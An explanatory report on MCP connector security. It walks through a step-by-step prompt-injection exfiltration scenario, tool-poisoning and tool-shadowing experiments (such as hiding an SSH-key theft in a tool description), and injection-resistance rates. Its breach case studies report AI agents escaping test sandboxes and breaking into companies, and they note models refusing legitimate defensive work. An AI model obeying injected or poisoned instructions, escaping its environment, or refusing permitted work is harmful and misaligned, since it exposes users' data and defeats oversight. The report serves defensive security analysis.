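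The flaw affected applications that held credentials for a real sign-in service and could connect to a server they did not fully control. It was present in versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 in September 2026. The corrected kit determines which sign-in server to expect before it fetches the details, and rejects them if they name a different server.

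Installing the new version is not always enough, and the maintainers cannot take the remaining steps for the people who use the kit. For the two unattended methods, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the right sign-in server. Version 1.30.0 includes a reminder to do this, but it is a type of warning that Python hides by default. Application makers also have to clear old registrations, which the kit had not tied to any sign-in server. If an application may have connected to an untrusted server, someone must replace its client secret and cancel its tokens at the sign-in service.

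### Five versions of the rules

MCP's sign-in rules changed four times in less than two years. Zhou and colleagues trace the versions up to November 2025.

| Version | Main rules for signing in to remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No sign-in requirement |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; support for dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Connectors must identify their sign-in server and reject tokens meant for others |
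| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred; dynamic registration kept mainly as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Assistants must check the issuer when the answer includes one; dynamic registration deprecated |

The June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) also required assistants to name the connector each token is for. According to Descope, which sells sign-in software, it removed default sign-in addresses that were in the earlier rules. Connectors that relied on those defaults had to change within three months of the March version to keep up.

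Client ID Metadata Documents replace dynamic registration. The client ID becomes a web address where the assistant's maker publishes the assistant's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the sign-in server reads them from that address. A stranger can no longer register a program under a well-known name with their own redirect address, unless they control the maker's website. The documents do not stop a malicious program on the employee's computer from posing as the assistant, because both can use a redirect address on that computer.

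The July 2026 version also requires an assistant to store its credentials separately for each sign-in server and never use one server's credentials at another. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) say that attacks that mix up two sign-in servers are more common where one assistant connects to many connectors. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the ideas are new. OAuth systems have needed the same checks for years, and the revision mostly explains how to apply them to MCP.

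Older servers lag partly because the standard allows it. Sign-in is still optional, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), deprecated features stay for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will remain until July 2027 at the earliest. The issuer check also depends on the sign-in server including its identity in its answer, which is recommended but not required. If the identity is missing and the server never advertised that it would include it, the assistant continues without the check.

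Zhou and colleagues blame the speed of the changes, and think many developers built only what they needed to make the connection work. That speed probably explains the slow move away from dynamic registration. It explains less well why 81 servers accepted missing or weakened PKCE, since MCP's rules have included PKCE for as long as they have included OAuth. A more likely reason is that a connector without these checks still works for honest users, so its operator sees no errors and gets no complaints.

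## How can access that was properly granted be misused?

Customer records can leak even when every sign-in follows the rules. The assistant in the customer-service example has a valid key to the customer database and a valid token for the employee's mailbox. An attacker who can influence the model's output can get the assistant to use both without stealing either. The assistant is then a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing records. The attacker's instructions can come from the data a connector returns or from the connector itself.

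### A complaint with instructions in it

Suppose an attacker fills in the company's complaint form. The message begins with a late delivery and ends with a paragraph meant for the assistant, which tells it to look up other customers in the same city and email their details to a certain address. The attack uses the ordinary steps of a tool call:

1. The employee asks for a summary of this customer's complaints.
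2. The database connector returns them, and the host adds the text to the conversation, including the attacker's paragraph.
3. The model treats that paragraph as part of the task and outputs a call for the other customers' records.
4. The host passes the call on, and the database accepts the key, which covers every customer.
5. The model outputs a "send mail" call with the records in the message and the attacker's address as the recipient.
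6. The email connector sends the message from the employee's own account.

Every credential here is genuine, and the credentials' permissions allow every action. The mail provider's log records an ordinary message from the employee. The host may label the complaint as a tool result, but the label doesn't stop the model from acting on its contents. If the host asks the employee to confirm each call, the employee has a chance to notice the strange address, but nobody has that chance in auto-run mode.

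The attack needs three things together: private data, text from someone untrusted, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the database key gave access only to this customer's file, the attacker would get back only their own complaint. If the assistant read only notes written by staff, the attacker could not give it instructions. If the assistant could not send anything, the stolen records would go no further than the employee's screen.

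The way out is often the hardest of the three to recognise. Data could still get out if the company removed "send mail" and kept "create draft", so that a person had to send every message. The draft is a reply to the customer, who is the attacker. The model could put other people's records at the bottom of a long draft, and an employee in a hurry might send it. A tool that fetches web pages is also a way out, because the address it requests can contain the data.

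### How often current models follow injected instructions

Models have become much better at ignoring instructions hidden in third-party material, known as indirect injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also dropped an older test called "Connectors" because recent models scored at or near the maximum.

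A failure rate of 0.21% is about one attempt in 480. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 of them would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. A single company would probably notice 500 strange complaints, but an attacker might avoid notice by spreading them across 500 companies. This calculation is only a rough guide to the danger. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

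The result also depends on who is attacking. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI used the same approach to train GPT-6 Astra and to produce the 99.79% figure, so that figure may make the model look more secure than it is. A test with Gray Swan, an outside company, is probably better evidence. It used 1,810 attacks selected from contests that Gray Swan ran earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The selected attacks are probably stronger than average, but they date from before GPT-6 Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

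An attack's chance of success also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, but the gap between the two settings is a good reason not to apply one figure to every connector.

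An assistant can also misuse its access when nobody has planted an instruction. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks in applications such as email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. With the usual policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%. In the tests for data leaks, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of cases with the policy and 4.3% without it, so the confirmation rules made little difference to its leaks. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so ordinary office work should produce fewer such errors.

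### Instructions from the connector

In tool poisoning, a connector's author hides instructions for the model in the tool descriptions. This puts a company at risk even if its AI system never reads complaints or outside email, because the tool descriptions are themselves untrusted text.

Li and Gao built a tool that adds two numbers, with an extra input called "sidenote". In the tool's description, they told the model to read the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and put the contents in the sidenote. When the user asked for a sum, the model read the key with the host's own file-reading tool, then sent it to the connector along with the two numbers.

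They tested ten combinations of host and model, five times each. In the tests that abused the hosts' built-in tools, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the poisoned description in all 35 runs, and GPT-4o in 7 of 15. Gemini sometimes flagged the instruction as abnormal but followed it anyway. A false error message worked even better on GPT-4o. When the tool falsely reported that an input was missing, GPT-4o went looking for that data in 14 of 15 runs. The error text is also harder for a user to catch, since the hosts did not display it.

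A poisoned tool can do damage without running. Suppose the company installs a document converter whose description gives a certain outside address as the real recipient of every email. The model reads all the tool descriptions before it chooses a tool, so it may put that address into a call to the legitimate email connector. Li and Gao call this tool shadowing. It worked with nearly every combination they tried on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but sometimes it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Three of the four hosts summarised tool calls by default, so the user would see that the email had been sent but not who had received it.

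Even hosts that show a tool call's details can make them easy to miss. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven applications in November 2025 and found that five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content. The approval boxes in Claude Desktop and Cline contained every input, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, which someone approving the twentieth call of the day is unlikely to do.

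The models in both studies are old, and current ones would probably refuse more of these instructions. It is uncertain how many more, because OpenAI's published rates do not separate poisoned descriptions from other third-party text.

### Two tools with the same name

Some mix-ups happen in the host, after the model has chosen correctly. Suppose the document converter also offers a tool called "send mail". The host adds a prefix to each name so the model can tell the two tools apart. Li and Gao found that Cursor ignored the prefix when running the call and always used whichever tool came first in the settings file. If the converter was listed first, the employee's message could go to the converter's author, even though the model had picked the email connector. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

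Names can also mislead the person who installs a connector. On npm, developers usually mark a connector by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of the service. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are presumably honest programmers who wrote connectors for the same service, but an attacker could easily publish a malicious package with a similar name, and a user could not tell from the name that it was malicious.

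### Real poisoning is rare

Li and Gao also looked for poisoning in public registries. In June and July 2025 they collected 67,057 entries from six registries and extracted tools from about 31,000 servers in four of them. Their software searched the tool descriptions for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and for attention-grabbing labels such as "important", and it flagged 18 servers. Li and Gao read the descriptions and found that most of these servers were demonstrations of the attack, including a deliberately vulnerable one for teaching. Five others had descriptions that instructed the model to use another tool, and their developers did not seem to realise that a host might pick the wrong one.

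Ordinary programming mistakes were far more common. The same search found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code, such as a tool that runs whatever text the model passes to it. Li and Gao checked 41 of them by hand and confirmed the flaws in 37. A poisoned description in one connector could lead the model to exploit such a flaw in another.

A year later, Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions in the same scan of 14,353 servers that detected token passthrough. Kraishan calculates from this, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.027% of servers contain openly worded poisoning. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories and had none to search elsewhere. With a sample of 4,238, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

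Backslash Security also looked for poisoning and backdoors, and found no obviously malicious servers but many carelessly built ones. The rate was much higher in a Queen's University study, which, according to VentureBeat, found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan warns that different scanners can produce very different rates from similar servers. The low figures seem more credible because Li and Gao read the descriptions their software flagged.

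All of these searches can find obvious instructions, but they can miss ones that a careful attacker has written to read like normal documentation. Kraishan also examined published code without running any servers, and a remote server can send descriptions that differ from its published code. The evidence therefore supports the claim that crude poisoning is rare in public registries, but it can't rule out a few well-hidden cases.

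### Connectors that change after approval

A connector's author can change it after a company has carefully checked and approved it. When a host restarts, it fetches the current tool descriptions, and Li and Gao found that the hosts did not check what had changed. Many settings files also start a local connector with a command that downloads the latest version from npm each time, so the company may run new code without anyone deciding to update.

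According to VentureBeat, version 1.0.16 of an email connector called postmark-mcp contained one new line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an attacker. A scan for poisoned tool descriptions would not have caught it, because the harmful part was in the code.

Kraishan measured how often connectors change, using a census of all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and Kraishan compared each version with the next for changes in the server's description, software packages and web address. About 51% of the 8,900 had changed at least one of these. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

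The 40.6% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because any rewording of a description counts as silent drift, even a corrected spelling mistake. Descriptions changed on 3,242 of the 8,900 servers (36.4%). Of the servers that changed, at least half first did so on the day they were published, which looks more like authors tidying a new entry than an attack.

The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different web host under the same registry name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and nothing in MCP alerts the people who use the server. An AI application that looks up the name again would send its requests, and possibly customer data, to the new address. An application that copied the old address into its settings would keep using it, even after the server's author had given it up.

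The census may also miss the most important changes, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. An author can rewrite a tool's instructions to the model without the change appearing in the registry.

Silent drift may still be useful as a warning sign. Servers with it had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code, most often accepting network connections without a sign-in. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both. The number of GitHub stars, which many people use as a sign of quality, had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses, although the most popular tenth of servers did somewhat better than the rest. The typical server in the census had one star, so the results describe what developers publish much more than what companies use.

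### Abandoned entries

Some registries only link to a connector's code, which is usually on GitHub. If the author deletes their GitHub account, the registry may keep the link. GitHub makes the account name available again after 90 days, and an attacker can then register it and publish a new connector at the old address. Users would find it through the same registry entry.

Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in four such registries, and 212 of them pointed to account names that anyone could register. Another 304 entries pointed to authors who had changed their account name. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one, but stops if someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository. The 212 and 304 entries together made up about 1% of the total. Li and Gao did not register any of the names, so they counted only opportunities for attack.

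An author can also lose control of a connector that is still active. The registry mcp.so published example settings with each entry, and its template had a space for a GitHub token. Li and Gao found that nine authors had put their own token there, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have rewritten the author's connector. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

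Dead links were still common in August 2026, when 2,548 servers in the official registry pointed to code repositories that no longer existed at the given address. Kraishan did not check how many of the account names in those links were available to register.

### Settings that start a program

Local connectors carry another risk, which doesn't involve the model. The host starts a local connector by running a command from a settings file. Some code editors and coding agents also read settings from the project folder, so that a team can share its connectors through a code repository. If the host starts these connectors automatically, a developer who opens a stranger's project runs whatever command the stranger wrote, even one that doesn't start a connector.

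The usual confirmation prompt gives no protection here, because it appears before a tool call and the program starts earlier. A host can ask for separate permission to start a project's connectors, but a developer who has just downloaded the project to work on it has good reason to agree. Some hosts also restart their connectors when the settings file changes, so anyone who can edit the repository could replace a harmless command, and the new one would run on colleagues' computers unless the host asked for permission again. An agent that can edit files could make the same change if it followed an injected instruction. Security researchers and software makers disagree about who should restrict these commands.

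A flaw in a connector program can have the same effect without a malicious settings file. VentureBeat describes one in mcp-remote, a package with more than 500,000 downloads. If a user connected mcp-remote to a hostile server, that server could run commands on the user's computer.

### Do ten connectors mean a 92% risk?

The best-known estimate of the risk of combining connectors comes from Pynt, which sells security software for the interfaces between programs. Pynt (2025) put the "exploitation risk" at 9% for one MCP server, 36% for two, above 50% for three and 92% for ten. VentureBeat reported the ten-server figure as a probability of exploitation.

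The original definition of high risk is narrower. Yosef, in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, checked whether each of 281 popular setups takes input from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages, and whether it has a sensitive capability, such as running code or changing files. The 9% that had both counted as high risk. The percentages therefore measure how often the conditions for an attack are present, without accounting for the chance that an attacker tries, that the model follows the attacker's instructions or that the user approves the call.

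The growth from 9% to 92% also needs an explanation. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula. If each server had an independent 9% chance of being high risk, the chance of at least one among ten would be 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%. But that leaves out combinations in which one server reads untrusted text and another has the sensitive capability. If a company picks n servers at random, the chance that the set contains both traits is:

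risk = 1 − A^n − B^n + C^n

A is the share of servers that take no untrusted input, B is the share with no sensitive capability, and C is the share with neither. The formula adds C^n back because A^n and B^n both include the sets in which no server has either trait.

Pynt writes that 72% of servers had a sensitive capability, 13% took untrusted input and 9% combined both. Read literally, the 9% is part of the other two groups, so 87% of servers took no untrusted input, 28% had no sensitive capability and 24% had neither. Ten servers picked at random would then have a 75% chance of including both features between them. Pynt's figures for this chance can be reproduced only if the three groups are separate, with 72% having just the capability, 13% just the untrusted input, 9% both and 6% neither. In that case, 78% of servers took no untrusted input and 19% had no sensitive capability.

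| Number of servers | Independent 9% risks | Overlapping groups, as Pynt words it | Separate groups | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% | Over 70% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% | 92% |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, so Yosef almost certainly used separate groups. If the groups really are separate, 81% of the servers had a sensitive capability, 22% took untrusted input, and Pynt described its own data wrongly. If Pynt's description is right instead, the risk for ten servers should be 75%.

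Both versions assume that companies choose connectors at random, which they don't. Ten connectors for a team's internal databases, for example, might never read outside text. The definition is also very broad, since something as basic as a file operation can count as a sensitive capability. By this standard, the email connector in the example is high risk on its own because it reads messages from strangers and can send mail, and so is almost any assistant that handles email.

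Pynt did show that such combinations can work in practice. In one setup, a crafted email arrived through one connector and led the agent to run the attacker's code through another. Pynt describes its high-risk servers as exploitable without human approval, yet its first recommendation is to make the host ask the user before every call. So the success of such an attack also depends on how the company has set up the host.

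Yosef's point about combinations holds whatever the right percentage is. In the customer-service example, the database connector supplies the private records and the hostile complaint, and the email connector provides a way to send the records out. The developer who chose the database connector and the employee who connected the mailbox each made a reasonable decision, and neither had reason to consider the two connectors together.

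## What happened in real breaches, and who could have stopped them?

Much of the research on connectors concerns hidden instructions and poisoned tools, but four real breaches that companies have publicly described were simpler. In three of them, attackers broke into a company that stored other people's credentials and targeted those credentials. In the fourth, an AI agent got out of a security test and copied another company's sales records.

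### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. These companies could connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations.

Many of these connections used OAuth tokens, which Salesloft kept in Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment. An outside firm also holds the mailbox token in the customer-service example. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as another approved app. But anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could also get into those customers' Salesforce records.

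The break-in began in Salesloft's GitHub account. An attacker had access to it from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. According to SpecterOps, Salesloft managed its deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could reach AWS. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub. The closing summary from Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, mentions stolen secrets and the use of GitHub access tokens, but not how the attacker obtained those tokens.

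Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce. In Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the attacker mainly wanted to find more credentials in the stolen records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

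The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its website, published a timeline of the breach, precise to the second. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several hours two days later working out how its support system was organised. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, although Cloudflare never asks for them.

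Several parties could revoke the OAuth tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, and Google later revoked the tokens for mailboxes. Each customer could also disconnect Drift from its own Salesforce account, as Cloudflare did on 25 August. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft could not revoke. It had to ask those customers to revoke the keys at each service.

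In its first notice, Salesloft said it had detected a security issue that day and had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce. By then the attacker had already finished the attack on Cloudflare. The attack could have been noticed earlier, because Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of internet addresses, and the attacker used others. If customers had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from the listed addresses, the attacker could not have used it from their own servers. Cloudflare now recommends restrictions of this kind, though they would not have stopped an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's systems.

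Google, Salesforce and Salesloft shared the job of notifying the affected organisations. Cloudflare received its notice on 23 August and told its own affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the attacker copied their support cases. Salesloft at first wrongly said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Workspace accounts. The search-software company Elastic never received a notice, but it investigated because it used Drift, and found one exposed mailbox.

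Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesloft also stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, improved its logging and reduced what its internal accounts could do. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, then reconnected them with new secrets, which it began rotating every week. It also wrote that it was responsible for the tools it chose, although the break-in had happened at a supplier.

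Drift was an AI product, but no model misbehaved in the breach, and the attacker could have stolen the same tokens from an ordinary web form with the same connections.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

A break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was linked to Context.ai, a small AI company. Both companies have confirmed the link in their own notices.

In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer office suite in which AI agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one employee of Vercel, which was not a customer, had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This gave Context.ai an OAuth token for the employee's account in Vercel's Google Workspace.

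An intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment in March 2026 and probably copied some users' tokens. The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to Lumma Stealer, malware that infected Context.ai in about February. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems containing environment variables that customers had stored for their applications. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back later. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked, which could include API keys and database passwords.

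The employee could have withdrawn the permission at any time. Vercel's Google administrators could have blocked the app or removed its access, and Google could have cancelled its tokens for every user, as it had done with Drift, but none of them had an obvious reason to. Customers separately had to replace their own keys at the services that issued them. Vercel warned that deleting a project, or even the whole account, would leave those keys working.

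Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer, and shut down the AWS environment and the consumer product. But it learned only in April, through information from Vercel and further checks, that the attacker had probably also taken tokens, which the shutdown could not cancel.

Vercel's bulletin does not explain how Vercel discovered the break-in. One customer wrote on X that on 10 April, nine days before the bulletin, OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked key. TrendAI includes this in its timeline but notes that it comes from a single source. If the customer is right, OpenAI gave one of the earliest warnings even though it had nothing to do with either connection. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters had claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million, but this early report also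 remains unverified.

Vercel contacted the customers it had identified, then widened its search and found a small number of additional compromised accounts. Context.ai contacted its own affected users after hearing from Vercel. In their notices, Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai's compromise, while Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant broad access. Both explanations can be true, and either company could have prevented this attack.

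Afterwards, Vercel gave environment variables safer default settings, added a page where a team can review all of them, and made its activity log easier to search. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026. These changes protect customers' secrets, but Vercel announced no new rules on which outside apps its own staff may connect, though it may have changed those rules without announcing it.

This was also ordinary token theft, with no sign that an AI model did anything unexpected. But the product's purpose probably mattered, because an agent meant to work across someone's applications needs access to them, which makes "Allow All" an easy choice.

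### OpenCode Console, October 2026

OpenCode is a widely used coding agent. Its makers also run OpenCode Console, an optional online service where a team can save its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google API key. Console uses the key for everyone on the team, so members never see it. The keys gave access to AI models, not to email or customer records, so the most likely harm from a theft was a large bill.

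OpenCode held the keys, and at least some of them were on a system it was retiring. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenCode told users about "unauthorized access to a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning". The intruder got in on the night of 16 October.

OpenCode could not cancel the keys itself. Customers had to cancel them through their accounts at the AI providers, or the providers could block them. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that a key still works after it is deleted from Console. A spending limit in Console does not protect customers either, because a thief can use the key directly with the provider.

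It is unclear who noticed first. OpenCode said it had identified the intrusion, but didn't say when it began. Some users found out from spending alerts or unexpected charges. OpenCode quickly emailed the affected users, on the morning of 17 October, and said they made up 1.4% of Console users. That percentage can't be converted into a number of people. The chief executive has claimed 13 million monthly users for OpenCode, but that is not a count of Console users.

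OpenCode said the keys "may have been exposed". Individual users reported losses of between $168 and $1,700, either on a single account or in total. Nobody has checked these figures, but some keys were almost certainly misused. According to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI said it was returning credits that its customers had lost in the attack. OpenCode also described the breach as part of a "large-scale distillation attack", an attempt to collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival on them. It did not explain the connection, and some experts doubted it. A thief could just as easily steal keys to sell them.

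After the theft, Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenCode said it was still working on refunds. To limit the damage from future thefts, The Hacker News advises customers to give each tool its own key and set a spending limit with the provider.

While responding to the attack, OpenCode's team used AI agents to analyse the attackers' code, but the models refused some of the work because of their security filters. OpenAI later gave the team access to models for verified defenders, which are less likely to refuse.

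Respan, which also runs a gateway that holds customers' AI provider keys, had a similar incident in June (Respan, 2026). It flagged suspicious use of those keys at 11 p.m. and replaced its own internal credentials about 90 minutes later. The affected customers could cancel the keys, but they did not hear from Respan for 15 hours. At 2 p.m. the next day, it asked them to replace their keys.

### WorkOS, October 2026

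WorkOS sells sign-in software, including for MCP servers. Its sales and marketing staff used an internal application that combined customer records, support conversations and Slack messages. Because this one program had access to several services, it posed much the same risk as a connector for an AI assistant, though it was not one.

WorkOS had unintentionally exposed an application to the internet, and the application accepted a weak, predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own computers. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escaped its isolated environment, found the application and signed in with that credential.

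WorkOS controlled the application, the weak credential and the application's connections to the services behind it, so it could cut off access without help from a supplier or customer. But it did not notice the agent's first visit on 25 October. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk, and an employee then saw unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. WorkOS took the application off the internet the same day, but the copying had already finished.

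The company began notifying customers on 2 November. The exposed data included contact details, account histories and summaries of sales calls and support discussions. Some support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users. The researcher came forward only after WorkOS published its first notice. An outside forensics firm compared the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs and confirmed that the agent was responsible. WorkOS relies on the researcher's word that the copied data was deleted.

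WorkOS fixed the application's sign-in, replaced the credentials for the connected services and restricted access to all its internal tools. It had already moved most of those tools to a platform with stronger protections, but had not yet moved this one.

WorkOS is the only one of the four cases in which an AI system's own behaviour caused the breach, but AI systems had escaped before. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) describes how Claude models got into real companies' systems because a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. Two of the three companies did not know about the breaches until Anthropic told them. Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in a security test had triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

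Human attackers can exploit weaknesses like these too. In March 2026, a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google sign-in. A flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the sign-in, leaving the server, which held an API key, open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

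### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had broken into Anthropic's business systems while taking part in its bug bounty programme. According to the article, Cathedral's human researchers tried to get in for a few days and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way through flaws in third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary information. Unlike the agent at WorkOS, they were working for people who wanted them to break in.

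Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, relaying the Washington Post, adds that Anthropic kept the software switched off until its makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. The case is relevant to how much a company depends on its suppliers, but the reports do not name the software or any credential, so it is unclear whether a connector was involved or who could have revoked its access.

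### Holders, revokers and detectors compared

| Incident | Who held the credential | Who could revoke it | Who noticed | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft | OAuth tokens: Salesloft, Salesforce, Google or the customer. API keys: the customer or the service that issued them | Salesloft reported the Salesforce problem; Google confirmed the mailbox thefts | None; token theft from an AI product |
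| Vercel | Context.ai | The employee, Vercel's administrators or Google | Context.ai noticed the intrusion; Vercel's information revealed the stolen token | None known; token theft from an AI product |
| OpenCode Console | OpenCode | The customer or the AI provider | OpenCode, and some customers who saw charges; the order is unclear | None known in the theft; models refused some defensive work |
| WorkOS | WorkOS | WorkOS | A WorkOS employee | An agent escaped a test and signed in |

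At least three parties could have cancelled the tokens in each of the Drift and Vercel breaches, so lack of power to revoke was not the main problem. A customer had little reason to cancel a token that seemed to be working normally, and only the company that stored the tokens was in a position to see someone copy them. Salesloft missed an attacker who had been in its GitHub account for months, and Context.ai detected the intruder but did not notice the tokens being stolen.

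With OpenCode and Respan, the response could be delayed even after the problem was detected. The company that noticed it had to reach every affected customer, and a stolen key kept working until the customer acted or the provider blocked it. WorkOS controlled every step, so it could cut the agent off the day it noticed the problem. But it had failed to notice the agent's access for five days, so putting one company in charge of everything shortens the response but doesn't guarantee that anyone is monitoring access.

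Most of the missed chances to stop these attacks were fairly ordinary precautions. Drift's customers could have restricted which addresses its token worked from, and Vercel could have prevented staff from granting broad access to unapproved apps. OpenCode could have removed the keys from its old system sooner, if Console no longer needed them there. WorkOS could have moved its last few applications to the safer platform. Two of the four breaches involved systems that the company was already replacing, which are easy to neglect because people expect them to be gone soon.

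These four cases are too few to show how often such breaches happen. They are also not a random sample, because each involved a company that eventually noticed something and published an account. Companies that never notice a theft can't report it, so detection is probably worse in general than it looks here.

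## Who owns connector security inside organisations today?

Most organisations can name a team responsible for what AI agents can access, though which team varies. Far fewer have a named owner for nearly all of the agents they run. Only one of the surveys on the subject covered connectors by name, so most of the evidence on connectors is indirect and comes from questions about agents, machine accounts, AI governance or security breaches in general.

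### Who decides what agents can access

The most detailed answers come from Baron, whose Aembit-funded survey of 228 IT and security professionals ran in January 2026.

Baron asked which team was primarily responsible for deciding how agents sign in and what they can access. Respondents most often named security (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) and identity teams (9%), which manage accounts and sign-in. Another 9% reported no clear owner, and the remaining 14% gave other answers.

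A second question concerned who is responsible after an agent does something unwanted. Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT (counted as one answer), 25% named development or engineering, and 18% named business or product owners. Another 9% said several teams shared the responsibility, 6% named the person who had set the agent to work, and 15% were unsure.

Security or IT decides what agents can access at 47% of the organisations, but only 28% of respondents would hold either team responsible for a mistake. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% named security or IT for access but not for responsibility. Some of them may have chosen shared responsibility or been unsure, so this doesn't prove that a fifth of the organisations blame the wrong team. But a full owner both controls a component and answers for it, and at many of these organisations nobody clearly does both.

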